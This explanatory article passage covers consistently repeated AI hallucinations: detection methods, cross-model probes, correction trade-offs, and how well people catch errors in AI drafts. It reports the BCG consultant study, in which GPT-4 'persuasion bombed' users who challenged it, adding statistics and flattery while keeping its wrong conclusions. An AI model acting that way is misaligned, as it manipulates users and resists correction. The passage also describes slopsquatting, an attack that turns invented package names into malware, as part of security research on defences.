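Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in nine models. They first had each model answer with its randomness switched off, so that it picked the most likely token at every step. When that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, which allows moderate randomness. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the first answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

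This is a strict test. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that all 15 samples contain it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so that error would count as inconsistent more often than not.

The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). The models were five versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore harder for a sampling check to find. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each. The share of errors that sampling can't detect is a quarter for the small model and half for the large one.

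Tan and colleagues don't know why these errors persist in larger models. They suggest that the cause is common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither explanation. Their evidence is also limited to short factual questions that models released in 2024 answered from memory. When a model misreads an invoice total, the right answer is in the prompt, so the error may have a different cause, and using a larger model could affect it differently.

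### What detectors make of a repeated error

The same study tested four kinds of detector. For each model, Tan and colleagues built one test set whose only errors were self-consistent and another whose only errors were inconsistent. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so the difference in a detector's score between the two sets shows how much harder the repeated errors are to find.

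These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is no better than ranking the answers by lottery:

| Detector | What it uses | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model found its own words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Self-check | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning among ten answers | 0.46 | 0.88 |
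| Probe trained on TriviaQA | The model's activations | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | The model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, where its scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models and both question sets.

AUROC can fall below 0.5 because of how the method scores repeated errors. In the simplest version, an error repeated in every sample has zero entropy, and so do most correct answers. When the error is compared with one of those answers, the tie counts as half. The remaining correct answers vary a little, so the method ranks them as riskier than the error. If 8% of correct answers vary, AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.46. A clerk who opened the records with the highest entropy first would reach the repeated errors last, along with most of the correct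 answers.

The other methods fail less badly. A model tends to give a high probability to an answer it always produces, so token probability is little help, and asking the model to judge its own answer relies on the same faulty knowledge. Probes did best, which suggests that the activations contain some sign of the error even when the answers don't. But the probes were less accurate when trained on questions from the other set.

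### Adding a second model's activations

A different model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error and found that only 9.6% of them led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore built a cross-model probe, which uses a second model, the verifier, to process the question and the first model's answer. One probe scores the first model's activations and another scores the verifier's. The final risk score is

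score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M comes from the model that wrote the answer, s_V comes from the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on separate validation data. If the writer's probe gives an answer a risk of 0.2, the verifier's gives it 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.5. The verifier doesn't write an answer of its own, so the check takes one pass through the second model. Methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra generations per question.

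For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding a verifier raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all four models and both question sets, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets. The second range is more relevant to users whose documents differ from the probe's training examples.

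It is less clear that the gain comes from combining two views. When the verifier was Llama 3.1 70B and the writer was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 0.85, and the verifier's probe alone scored 0.874 against 0.879 for the mixture, so adding the writer's probe raised the score by only 0.005. With the small Llama 3.2 3B as verifier, the two probes scored 0.825 and 0.813 separately and 0.845 together, so combining them did help. The first result is encouraging for users of commercial models, who can't see those models' activations, because they would lose little by relying on the verifier alone.

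The 9.6% figure also calls for caution because it covers only one pair of models. The second model is five times the size of the first, so we would expect it to answer many of those questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that judge models voting together did no better than the best single judge, which suggests that the judges make some of the same mistakes. A field where every answer can be checked against a registry gives a more reliable test of how much models' errors overlap.

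### Invented package names

Programmers build software from packages, which are bundles of existing code that they install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package name is like an order number on a form because both are short values that either appear in a known list or don't.

*We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, is the standard study of package names that models invent. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models named packages that didn't exist. They collected 205,474 distinct invented names and also analyzed how repeatable the names were.

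*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports how often newer models repeat errors in a similar field, the name of a skill. A skill is an add-on that an AI agent can load to do a particular job, and models asked to recommend one sometimes invent a name. The researchers ran 500 prompts ten times on each of seven model configurations and counted how often each prompt's most frequent invented name appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that name in 7.8 runs out of 10 on average, and in all ten runs in 53% of cases. In those cases, a check that compares the ten answers would find no disagreement. Picking the most frequent name after the runs raises the average somewhat, but doing so can't turn random variation into a figure like 53%.

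#### Why repetition helps an attacker

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model thousands of programming questions, notes the package names it invents and registers malicious packages under them. When a developer later asks something similar, the model suggests the same name, the developer's software finds that it exists, and the attacker's code runs. The attack would hardly work if the model invented a new name each time, because the attacker has to register the name before the victim receives it. *PackMonitor* (2026), which describes a defence that monitors the model's output during generation, warns that attackers can collect the names that models invent most often.

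Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested the prompts from the Spracklen study on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. Because each model answered each prompt only once, the study shows how much different models repeat each other's errors but can't show how consistently a single model repeats its own.

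All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These names make up 42% of all invented references (2,699 of 6,363) but under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names. The second figure seems to agree with Tan and colleagues that errors belong mostly to one model. Most invented names are rare and limited to a few models, but the frequent ones often come from all five. A second model would therefore be a weaker check on invented package names than the count of distinct names suggests, especially if it tended to accept names it would have invented itself.

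Attacks appear to be less common than the opportunities for them. Of the 2,282 names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Others may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Churilov did not inspect most of the packages. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

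#### Why it also helps a defender

A defender can run the same prompts as the attacker and put the invented names on a blocklist. This is efficient because a small share of the names accounts for many of the inventions. In Churilov's data, a list of 104 entries would cover 42% of invented references, and in the skills study the 500 most frequent names covered 57% of invented recommendations. These shares would probably be lower in later use, because the lists were tested on the same runs that supplied their names. After Churilov disclosed an earlier version of the shared list, PyPI's security team reported that the registry's existing list of prohibited names and its naming rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration.

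A registry lookup catches every name that doesn't exist, including rare ones, but it accepts a hallucinated name once somebody registers it. A blocklist containing that name still stops it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) suggests that this is not a marginal case. In 385 runs of coding models on local machines, a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as hallucinated, and about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. One of them, "pil", accounted for 36 flags, though the package developers normally want is called Pillow. Some of these flags may be false alarms, because the classifier flagged existing packages based on suspicious-looking descriptions, and its list includes a name used by a real Mozilla project.

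Blocklists can also raise false alarms. Churilov's earlier list of shared names included 26 Python names that came only from correct code. Python programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it, and the first analysis confused the two. A company that blocked those 26 names wherever they appeared would have rejected working programs. Publishing a list could also, in theory, help attackers. Churilov's list was accidentally public for about six months. The published names were not registered noticeably more often than the others, but the comparison was too small to detect an increase from 1% to anything below about 10%.

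### Asking again with the faulty item named

Detecting a repeated error doesn't supply the right value. If a check rejects 420 when the correct value is 240, a person or program still has to find 240, and rerunning the same prompt will produce 420 again.

Asking the model to review its own work is the simplest remedy, but it helps only modestly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several remedies on eight models, some of them very small. Without any defence, 24.7% of the Python packages that the models named did not exist. Self-refinement, in which the model revises its own answer, lowered this to 19.0%, but switching off the randomness in the models' output lowered it almost as much, to 19.3%. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant material to consult before it answers, lowered the rate to 11.5%. New information seems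 to have helped the models more than reviewing their own answers did.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) tested a more specific prompt. In its task, a model answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which links such as "is the capital of" join named things. Software first retrieves the part of the graph relevant to the question, and the model must choose its answers from the names in that part. A small trained detector then estimates whether each proposed answer is hallucinated, using the question, the retrieved facts and the answer's position among them.

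Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers Sydney. If the detector flags Sydney, the software sends the model the same question and facts, its previous answer, and a note that Sydney was flagged. The detector then checks the new answer. This repeats until the detector flags nothing or five rounds have passed.

The detector can in principle catch an error that the model would repeat every time, because it doesn't rely on the model's answers varying. On WebQSP, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it scored an F1 of 82.0 out of 100, against 61.2 for a method that compared ten sampled answers. On PUGG, a set of questions in Polish, the sampling method did slightly better, at 85.5 against 84.3.

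Correction improved the answers on all three question sets. The table gives F1, which allows partial credit when a question has several right answers, and exact match, which requires the whole set to be right.

| Question set | F1 before | F1 after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 | 42.8 | 60.4 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 57.2 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 68.8 |
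| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 | 45.3 | 62.3 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that users could stop there to save money. Many of the other questions went through all five rounds and still had at least one flagged answer. The model may have kept answering incorrectly, or the detector may have kept flagging a correct answer.

Even after correction, between 31% and 40% of the answer sets were not exactly right. Some of those questions could not be answered correctly because the retrieval step had not fetched the right name, and asking again used the same facts. An invoice scan that cuts off the total would cause the same problem. An answer can also be wrong when the loop ends with no flags. For example, a model told to replace Sydney could choose another wrong city that the detector misses.

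The study compares answers before and after the whole procedure, so it doesn't separate the benefit of naming the faulty item from the benefit of a second attempt. Each detector also needed labelled answers from the system it was checking, so a company would first have to collect its own corrected records. A log of users' edits during review could supply them.

### Correction that damages right answers

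A correction method can change right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) measured this with six methods that alter a model's activations or its choice of words while it writes. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two rates describe the damage:

- The corruption rate is the share of originally correct answers that a method spoils when it intervenes everywhere.
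- The preservation rate is the share of correct answers that stay correct when a detector decides where the method may intervene.

Intervening everywhere made between 26% and 90% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, the rate for each of the six methods was between 54% and 64%. One of these methods, DoLa, adjusts each word by comparing the model's early and late layers. In the test of defences on package names, DoLa raised the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3%.

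The detector that Nielsen and colleagues propose as a trigger is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can compute an exact probability for a list of numbers. They trained it on 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers to learn which activations are typical of correct ones. At each step of writing it computes

S = −log(probability of the current activations)

so a high S means that the activations are unusual for a correct answer. The strength of the intervention is

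β = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(S − τ))

where τ is a threshold set on validation data. When β is below a small value such as 0.05, the model writes as normal. Otherwise the software takes the most likely next tokens, eight by default, works out the activations that each would lead to, and chooses the token with the highest value of

log(probability of the token) − β × (S after that token)

A likely word can therefore lose to a less likely one that leads back to familiar territory.

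With this trigger, the method preserved an average of 79.3% of correct answers and failed to preserve the other 20.7%. Without it, the corruption rate averaged 53.7%. The paper's own definition makes 53.7% the rate without the trigger, although its abstract presents that figure as the level to which the system reduces corruption. Results varied widely between models and runs, with standard deviations of about 25 percentage points for both averages.

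The test also made correction look safer than it would be on most forms, because half the answers were wrong to begin with. On trivia questions, the method without its trigger left accuracy at 49%, so it spoiled about as many answers as it repaired. With the trigger, accuracy rose to 72%. A form-filling system that is right 95% of the time has far more correct values to spoil. The formula for the residual error rate needs another term:

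r = h(1 − dc) + (1 − h)s

where s is the share of correct values that the correction step makes wrong. Take the earlier example of 50 wrong fields in 1,000, with 80% of errors detected and 90% of those corrected. If s is zero, 14 errors remain. If s is 20.7%, the step adds about 197 new errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. In this example correction helps only if it spoils fewer than 3.8% of correct values. If half the fields were wrong, the limit would be 72%.

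We can't predict the value of s for an invoice system from these small models and short questions. But the arithmetic explains why Sawczyn and colleagues could get good results from an imperfect detector. Between 46% and 63% of the entries in their test sets were hallucinated answers, so most flags were probably justified. The arithmetic also suggests a cautious default for accurate systems, which is to keep the original value, show the proposed correction next to it and let a rule or a person choose.

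A trigger can also miss errors that a model repeats. The circuit's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on three of the question sets, but 0.66 to 0.81 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions that a model is likely to repeat once it has learned them. Even when the trigger works, the correction can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked what to take for a viral infection and answered "antibiotics". The corrected answer advised against taking any medication for a virus, which removes a well-known mistake but also rules out antiviral drugs.

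### Which repeated errors can be removed

The best remedy depends on whether the right value is recorded somewhere, whether other models make the same mistake, and whether the wrong value is ever correct in other cases. The table applies these criteria to errors from earlier examples. Its entries are inferences, since none of these studies tested all three remedies on forms.

| Repeated error | Outside source | Different model | Blocklist |
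|---|---|---|---|
| GBR as the code for sterling | Yes, a list of codes | Yes, if it knows the code | Yes |
| PO-7719 on an invoice with no order number | Yes, the order book | Yes, if it leaves the field blank | Only until the model invents another number |
| An invented package name | Yes, until someone registers it | Only if it doesn't share the error | Yes |
| A total of 420 misread from 240 | Only by reading the invoice again or finding a separate record | Often, unless the print misleads both | No, because other invoices do total 420 |
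| A real surgical code that doesn't fit the operation | No, the code is in the catalogue | Only if it understands the report better | No, because the code is right for other operations |

Blocklists work for names and codes because the same string is wrong wherever it appears. They don't work for amounts, dates and doses, because whether a value is wrong depends on the document. A blocklist also removes the wrong value without providing the right one, so the field must be allowed to stay blank.

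Checking against an outside source is the most dependable remedy, provided the error can't get into that source. Purchasing staff fill in the order book before the invoice arrives, so it is safer to check against than the ledger, which may already contain PO-7719.

For errors of meaning, such as the surgical code, a different model is often the only automatic check. It should come from another developer and be at least as capable as the first. Tan and colleagues found that larger verifiers did better and that, of two small verifiers of the same size, the one from a different family helped more. Churilov's shared names show the limit of this check. If both models learned the same mistake from similar training text, they will agree on it even when asked repeatedly. Only a person who knows the case or a record made independently of the models can then show that the answer is wrong.

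## How many errors do users catch?

A person can expose an error that two models share if they notice it. Edit logs omit the errors that users miss, so the best evidence on how often people notice errors comes from experiments. In these, researchers plant a known number of errors in the material and count the ones that people miss.

### Faulty drafts in a simulated inbox

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe a simulation that they and their colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors:

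- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in AI-generated replies to patient messages, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each of the four errors. Only one physician fixed all four.

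Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the record. In a survey afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

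The researchers looked at what physicians changed, not what they noticed, so the one-third success rate is the share of errors that people both detect and correct. This is the product dc in the formula for the residual error rate. If clerks did no better on 1,000 fields with 50 errors, about 33 errors would remain.

That rate is a rough guide because it comes from four errors and 20 physicians. If 7 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate for similar physicians could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. All 20 worked from drafts, so the simulation also doesn't measure how many would have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug when writing their own reply. Of the four errors, the misspelled medicine name is most like an error on a form, and most physicians missed that too.

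Physicians might catch more or fewer errors in real work than in the simulation. They have more reason to take care when they know the patient and are responsible for the reply. But the researchers suspect that physicians in the simulation became less attentive because most drafts needed no correction, even though 22% were faulty. A form-filling system that is wrong 5% of the time would give its users even less practice at finding errors.

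### Wrong advice in randomized trials

Automation bias is the usual explanation for such misses. Researchers can test for it by randomly assigning professionals to receive good or bad advice and comparing their results.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model since superseded. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

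| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three with bad advice, that advice lowered the share of correct first-choice diagnoses in those cases by about 37 points. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably greater, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

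Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but part of the gap could arise because correct advice helped the control group on the three cases where the other group got wrong advice. Separating this benefit from the harm of accepting wrong advice would require a third group that works without AI. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include a group of radiologists who worked without AI. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Those outside the unaided group also received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats. The researchers used the model's own mistakes rather than planting errors. They knew the right diagnosis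 for each case, so they could count how often radiologists accepted a wrong one from the model.

| Format of the model's advice | Wrong diagnoses, of 20 | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis | Radiologists who gave the same right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 7 | 63–80% | 75–88% |
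| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. For the ranked list, the table counts only the diagnosis at the top.

On average, no aided group did worse than the unaided radiologists. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 percentage points better, while the other groups' gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points could have been due to chance. So people can follow wrong advice in particular cases and still benefit from the advice overall, which the comparison in the Pakistani trial could not show.

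However, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Radiologists in the step-by-step group rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, or 2.8 of the 4 that each of them saw. They also rejected 6% to 9% of the right ones, or 1 to 1.5 of the other 16. Since the group still scored below GPT-4, it must have lost more right answers than it gained. The radiologists can therefore have corrected at most about half of the wrong diagnoses they rejected.

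Correcting an error is harder for a radiologist than for a payments clerk, who can look up the right total on the invoice. A radiologist who doubts a diagnosis has to make a better one from the same scan.

### Explanations, labels and highlighting

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting a model's errors. The radiologists followed wrong advice 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. They accepted correct advice more often with the reasoning. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The prompt that asked for reasoning also produced more correct diagnoses, 16 of 20, compared with 15 and 13 for the other two formats. The reasoning format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for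 this difference, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five options followed a wrong first choice at least twice as often as those in the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering anything outside it. Software that offers a clerk five possible billing codes could have the same effect when the right code is not among them.

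Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step versions averaged 189 words, three times the length of the plain ones. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the gain over unaided radiologists from 12.2 points to 4.6.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial from 2026, tested a short label on 72 physicians with AI training. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As a general cue, the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

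Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. The treatment group received both cues, so the trial can't show which one helped. The score measures the quality of a diagnosis, so it can't be converted directly into the share of errors physicians caught.

Other models supply the rating, so the light will be green if all three make the same error. A physician who has learned to rely on the colors may then look less closely than one with no light.

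The same concern applies to highlighting, which Biro and Ratwani recommend for critical items such as medicine names. Highlighting every medicine name directs attention without suggesting that any of them is right or wrong. Suppose the software instead highlights only doubtful words, and that a reviewer without this aid catches a third of 50 errors, about 17. With highlighting, the reviewer catches 90% of the highlighted errors but stops reading everything else:

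| Errors the detector highlights, of 50 | Errors the reviewer catches |
|---|---|
| 35 | About 32 |
| 19 | About 17 |
| 15 | About 14 |

In this example, highlighting helps only if the detector finds more than about 37% of the errors. The weakest model judge that Ren and colleagues tested found 28%. Any detector would help a reviewer who kept reading the unmarked fields, so designers need to measure what users do with both marked and unmarked fields.

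Links to sources can create false confidence too. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people tended to trust output with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once people checked the references and found them inaccurate, so links help users who open them.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

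Some users check an answer by questioning the model that wrote it. A study of management consultants suggests that this is a poor substitute for looking at the source. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* brought the study wider attention in May 2026, and Walsh describes its method in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

The consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies to 72 consultants who tried to validate its answers. When these consultants asked for clarification or pointed out problems, the model tended to argue harder for its original conclusion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". It first added statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, the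 model apologized, praised the consultant and promised greater effort, but didn't change its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the volume of unrequested data could lead users to override their own expert judgment. This could happen on a small scale when a clerk asks a model whether the drills invoice really comes to 420. If the model has misread the price, it might show that 3 × 140 = 420. The arithmetic is correct and the explanation looks careful, but the total printed on the invoice is 240.

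*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 are those who tried to validate the model's output, about 70% of the consultants never challenged it in the conversation, although some may have checked its figures elsewhere.

Downes, a writer on education and technology, criticizes the study because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and because its task may not have a correct answer. The model's age is a serious limit, since developers have retrained their models many times since then and a current one may concede too readily instead. That would be no better as a check on errors, because a model that concedes whenever a user objects will also change correct values.

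The objection about the task matters because holding to a defensible recommendation is not a fault. But BCG's account of an experiment with 758 of its consultants describes a business problem that had a right answer, and on which the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. This appears to be the same task as in the study of persuasion. Even so, that study measured how the model replied, and its classification of tactics doesn't show what share of wrong answers the consultants caught.

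Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers instead of confident ones, and running separate models as critics. Checking outside the chat is the easiest to apply to forms, because the invoice is usually one click away.

### Reviewers who already know the facts

People should catch more errors when they can compare the output with their own account of the facts. Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied such a case at Yale in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*. In May 2025, all 104 first-year medical students wrote a note without AI after one station of a practical examination. An AI scribe then drafted a note, which the students used to revise their own.

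Axios reports that the revised notes generally kept the quality of the originals, although the scribe's drafts often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Two-thirds of the students called the drafts a helpful starting point, and 21% said the scribe might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note.

The result is consistent with the idea that writing first protects a reviewer, since a student whose own note records how long a cough has lasted doesn't need to notice that the draft omits it. But Talwalkar's team did not randomize the students. Every student wrote first and revised second, so no group started from the scribe's draft, which is how doctors normally use these products. The study also measured the quality of whole notes, which can stay the same when a student fixes one error and adopts another.

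The 2026 review *For the record*, which covers voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a fall of 88%, compared with the 33% of errors that physicians fixed in the simulated inbox. The kind of error may explain much of the difference. A wrongly transcribed word often makes no sense in its sentence, which may make it easier to notice than a language model's error, which usually fits.

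Omissions are harder to notice. Biro and Ratwani also describe a one-day test in which pairs of researchers and physicians acted out 11 real consultations while two AI scribes took notes. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, almost three per note, and omissions were the most common kind.

### What users say they notice

Surveys cover far more ordinary use than experiments do. In December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used it, 68% said they had personally encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

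Among those who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, such as answers that contradicted each other or were plainly wrong. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These signs would not help with PO-7719, which looks like any other order number.

After the experience, trust in the model stayed the same for 49% of participants, fell slightly for 20% and fell sharply for 31%. Some said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One would trust an answer completely if being wrong didn't matter, but only 70% to 80% if it did.

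The 68% is a share of people, so it can't serve as a detection rate. It includes anyone who catches even one error in a hundred, and a person who misses every error would honestly answer "no". One participant described this difficulty, saying "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Calculating a detection rate would have required each person's outputs and a count of the errors in them.

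*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports how many hallucinations people caught. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 27 people, mostly students, with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Each person judged 120 sentences that a small model had written about 60 images, with one correct sentence and one containing a hallucination for each image. Participants saw an image for six seconds, read the sentence one word at a time, and then said whether it matched.

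Participants were right 84.3% of the time. On hallucinated sentences, their accuracy was 91% for errors about how things related to each other, 89% for errors about which things were present, and 86% for errors about attributes such as number. These differences were not statistically significant. All three figures are above the overall average, so participants must have done worse on correct sentences. If there were equal numbers of correct and hallucinated sentences, participants would have wrongly rejected roughly one correct sentence in five. At that rate, a form with 950 correct fields would produce about 190 false alarms.

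The recordings suggest that noticing an error begins with attention. Within about 50 to 280 milliseconds, participants' brains responded more strongly to hallucinated words they recognized than to ones they missed. Researchers associate these early signals with attention. Signals linked to fitting a word's meaning into its context appear later, from about 280 milliseconds, and also differed between recognized and missed hallucinations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missed hallucinations did not trigger the usual checking process.

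It is unclear whether people pay more attention to a word because something about it seems wrong, or are more likely to spot the error because they are already concentrating. Software used to predict hallucinations from the recordings did less well on the ones that people had missed, so reading a clerk's brain activity would be least useful for catching the errors that the clerk misses.

The 84.3% would be too optimistic for an office. The participants' only task was to look for mismatches, they knew errors were coming, and half the sentences contained one. They judged a single short sentence about an image they had just studied. A clerk has to get payments out, may see one wrong field in 20, and has to decide for each field whether opening the invoice is worth the trouble.

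### When review works and when it becomes a formality

Review works best when the reviewer has something to check against, such as a memory of the consultation or an open invoice. A physician who reads a fluent reply about a stomach bug has to think of the alternative diagnosis unaided, and 15 of 20 physicians did not. Having users enter their own value first, as the Yale students in effect did, reduces this problem but is practical for only a few fields.

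Review also has to fit into the working day. Biro and Ratwani report that a scribe's note takes almost four and a half minutes to correct, so a doctor with 20 notes would spend about an hour and a half correcting them. They add that primary care physicians receive almost 50 messages a day, and checking 50 drafts at two minutes each would take another 100 minutes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies. If an employer is already counting on the time the model should save, users have to either fall behind or approve text they haven't read.

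Whether users check AI output also depends on whether anyone cares about the result. Axios describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Requiring approval doesn't change this. In the simulated inbox, over a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

Managers can look for signs that approval has become routine. A 200-word reply takes most of a minute to read, so an approval after five seconds means that nobody read it, but a slow approval doesn't prove that someone did. A better test is to plant known errors among the real records, as the researchers did. If a team catches 26 of 40 planted errors in a month, its detection rate is about 65%, with a plausible range from 50% to 78%. The planted errors have to match the mix of errors the model makes, and the software has to remove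 any that reviewers miss before the payments go out.

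## How soon are errors found, and does the timing matter?

Errors do the least harm when they are found before anyone acts on them. "How soon" can mean three things. Computing delay is the time a check takes to run, from a few milliseconds for the fastest detectors to several seconds for a model that reasons before it answers. The stage of work is the step at which the check runs, such as before or after an invoice enters the accounts. Calendar time is how long an error that passed every check stays in use until someone notices it.

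A fast check can still run too late. A detector that flags PO-7719 in 60 milliseconds can't prevent the payment if the company runs the detector only in a month-end audit.

### How a wrong figure becomes approved prose

Researchers can test whether timing matters by running the same check at different steps. In the workshop paper *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed planted errors through a chain of four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings. The Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns them into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks that the prose is consistent. Each later agent receives only the text from the agent before it, so the Reviewer can't consult the filings.

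In one example, the Researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of what the company sells, as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate an annual increase of 8.3%. The Writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" caused by supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the passage as well-structured analysis. Anyone checking the 8.3% now has to work out which two figures it came from and look up both.

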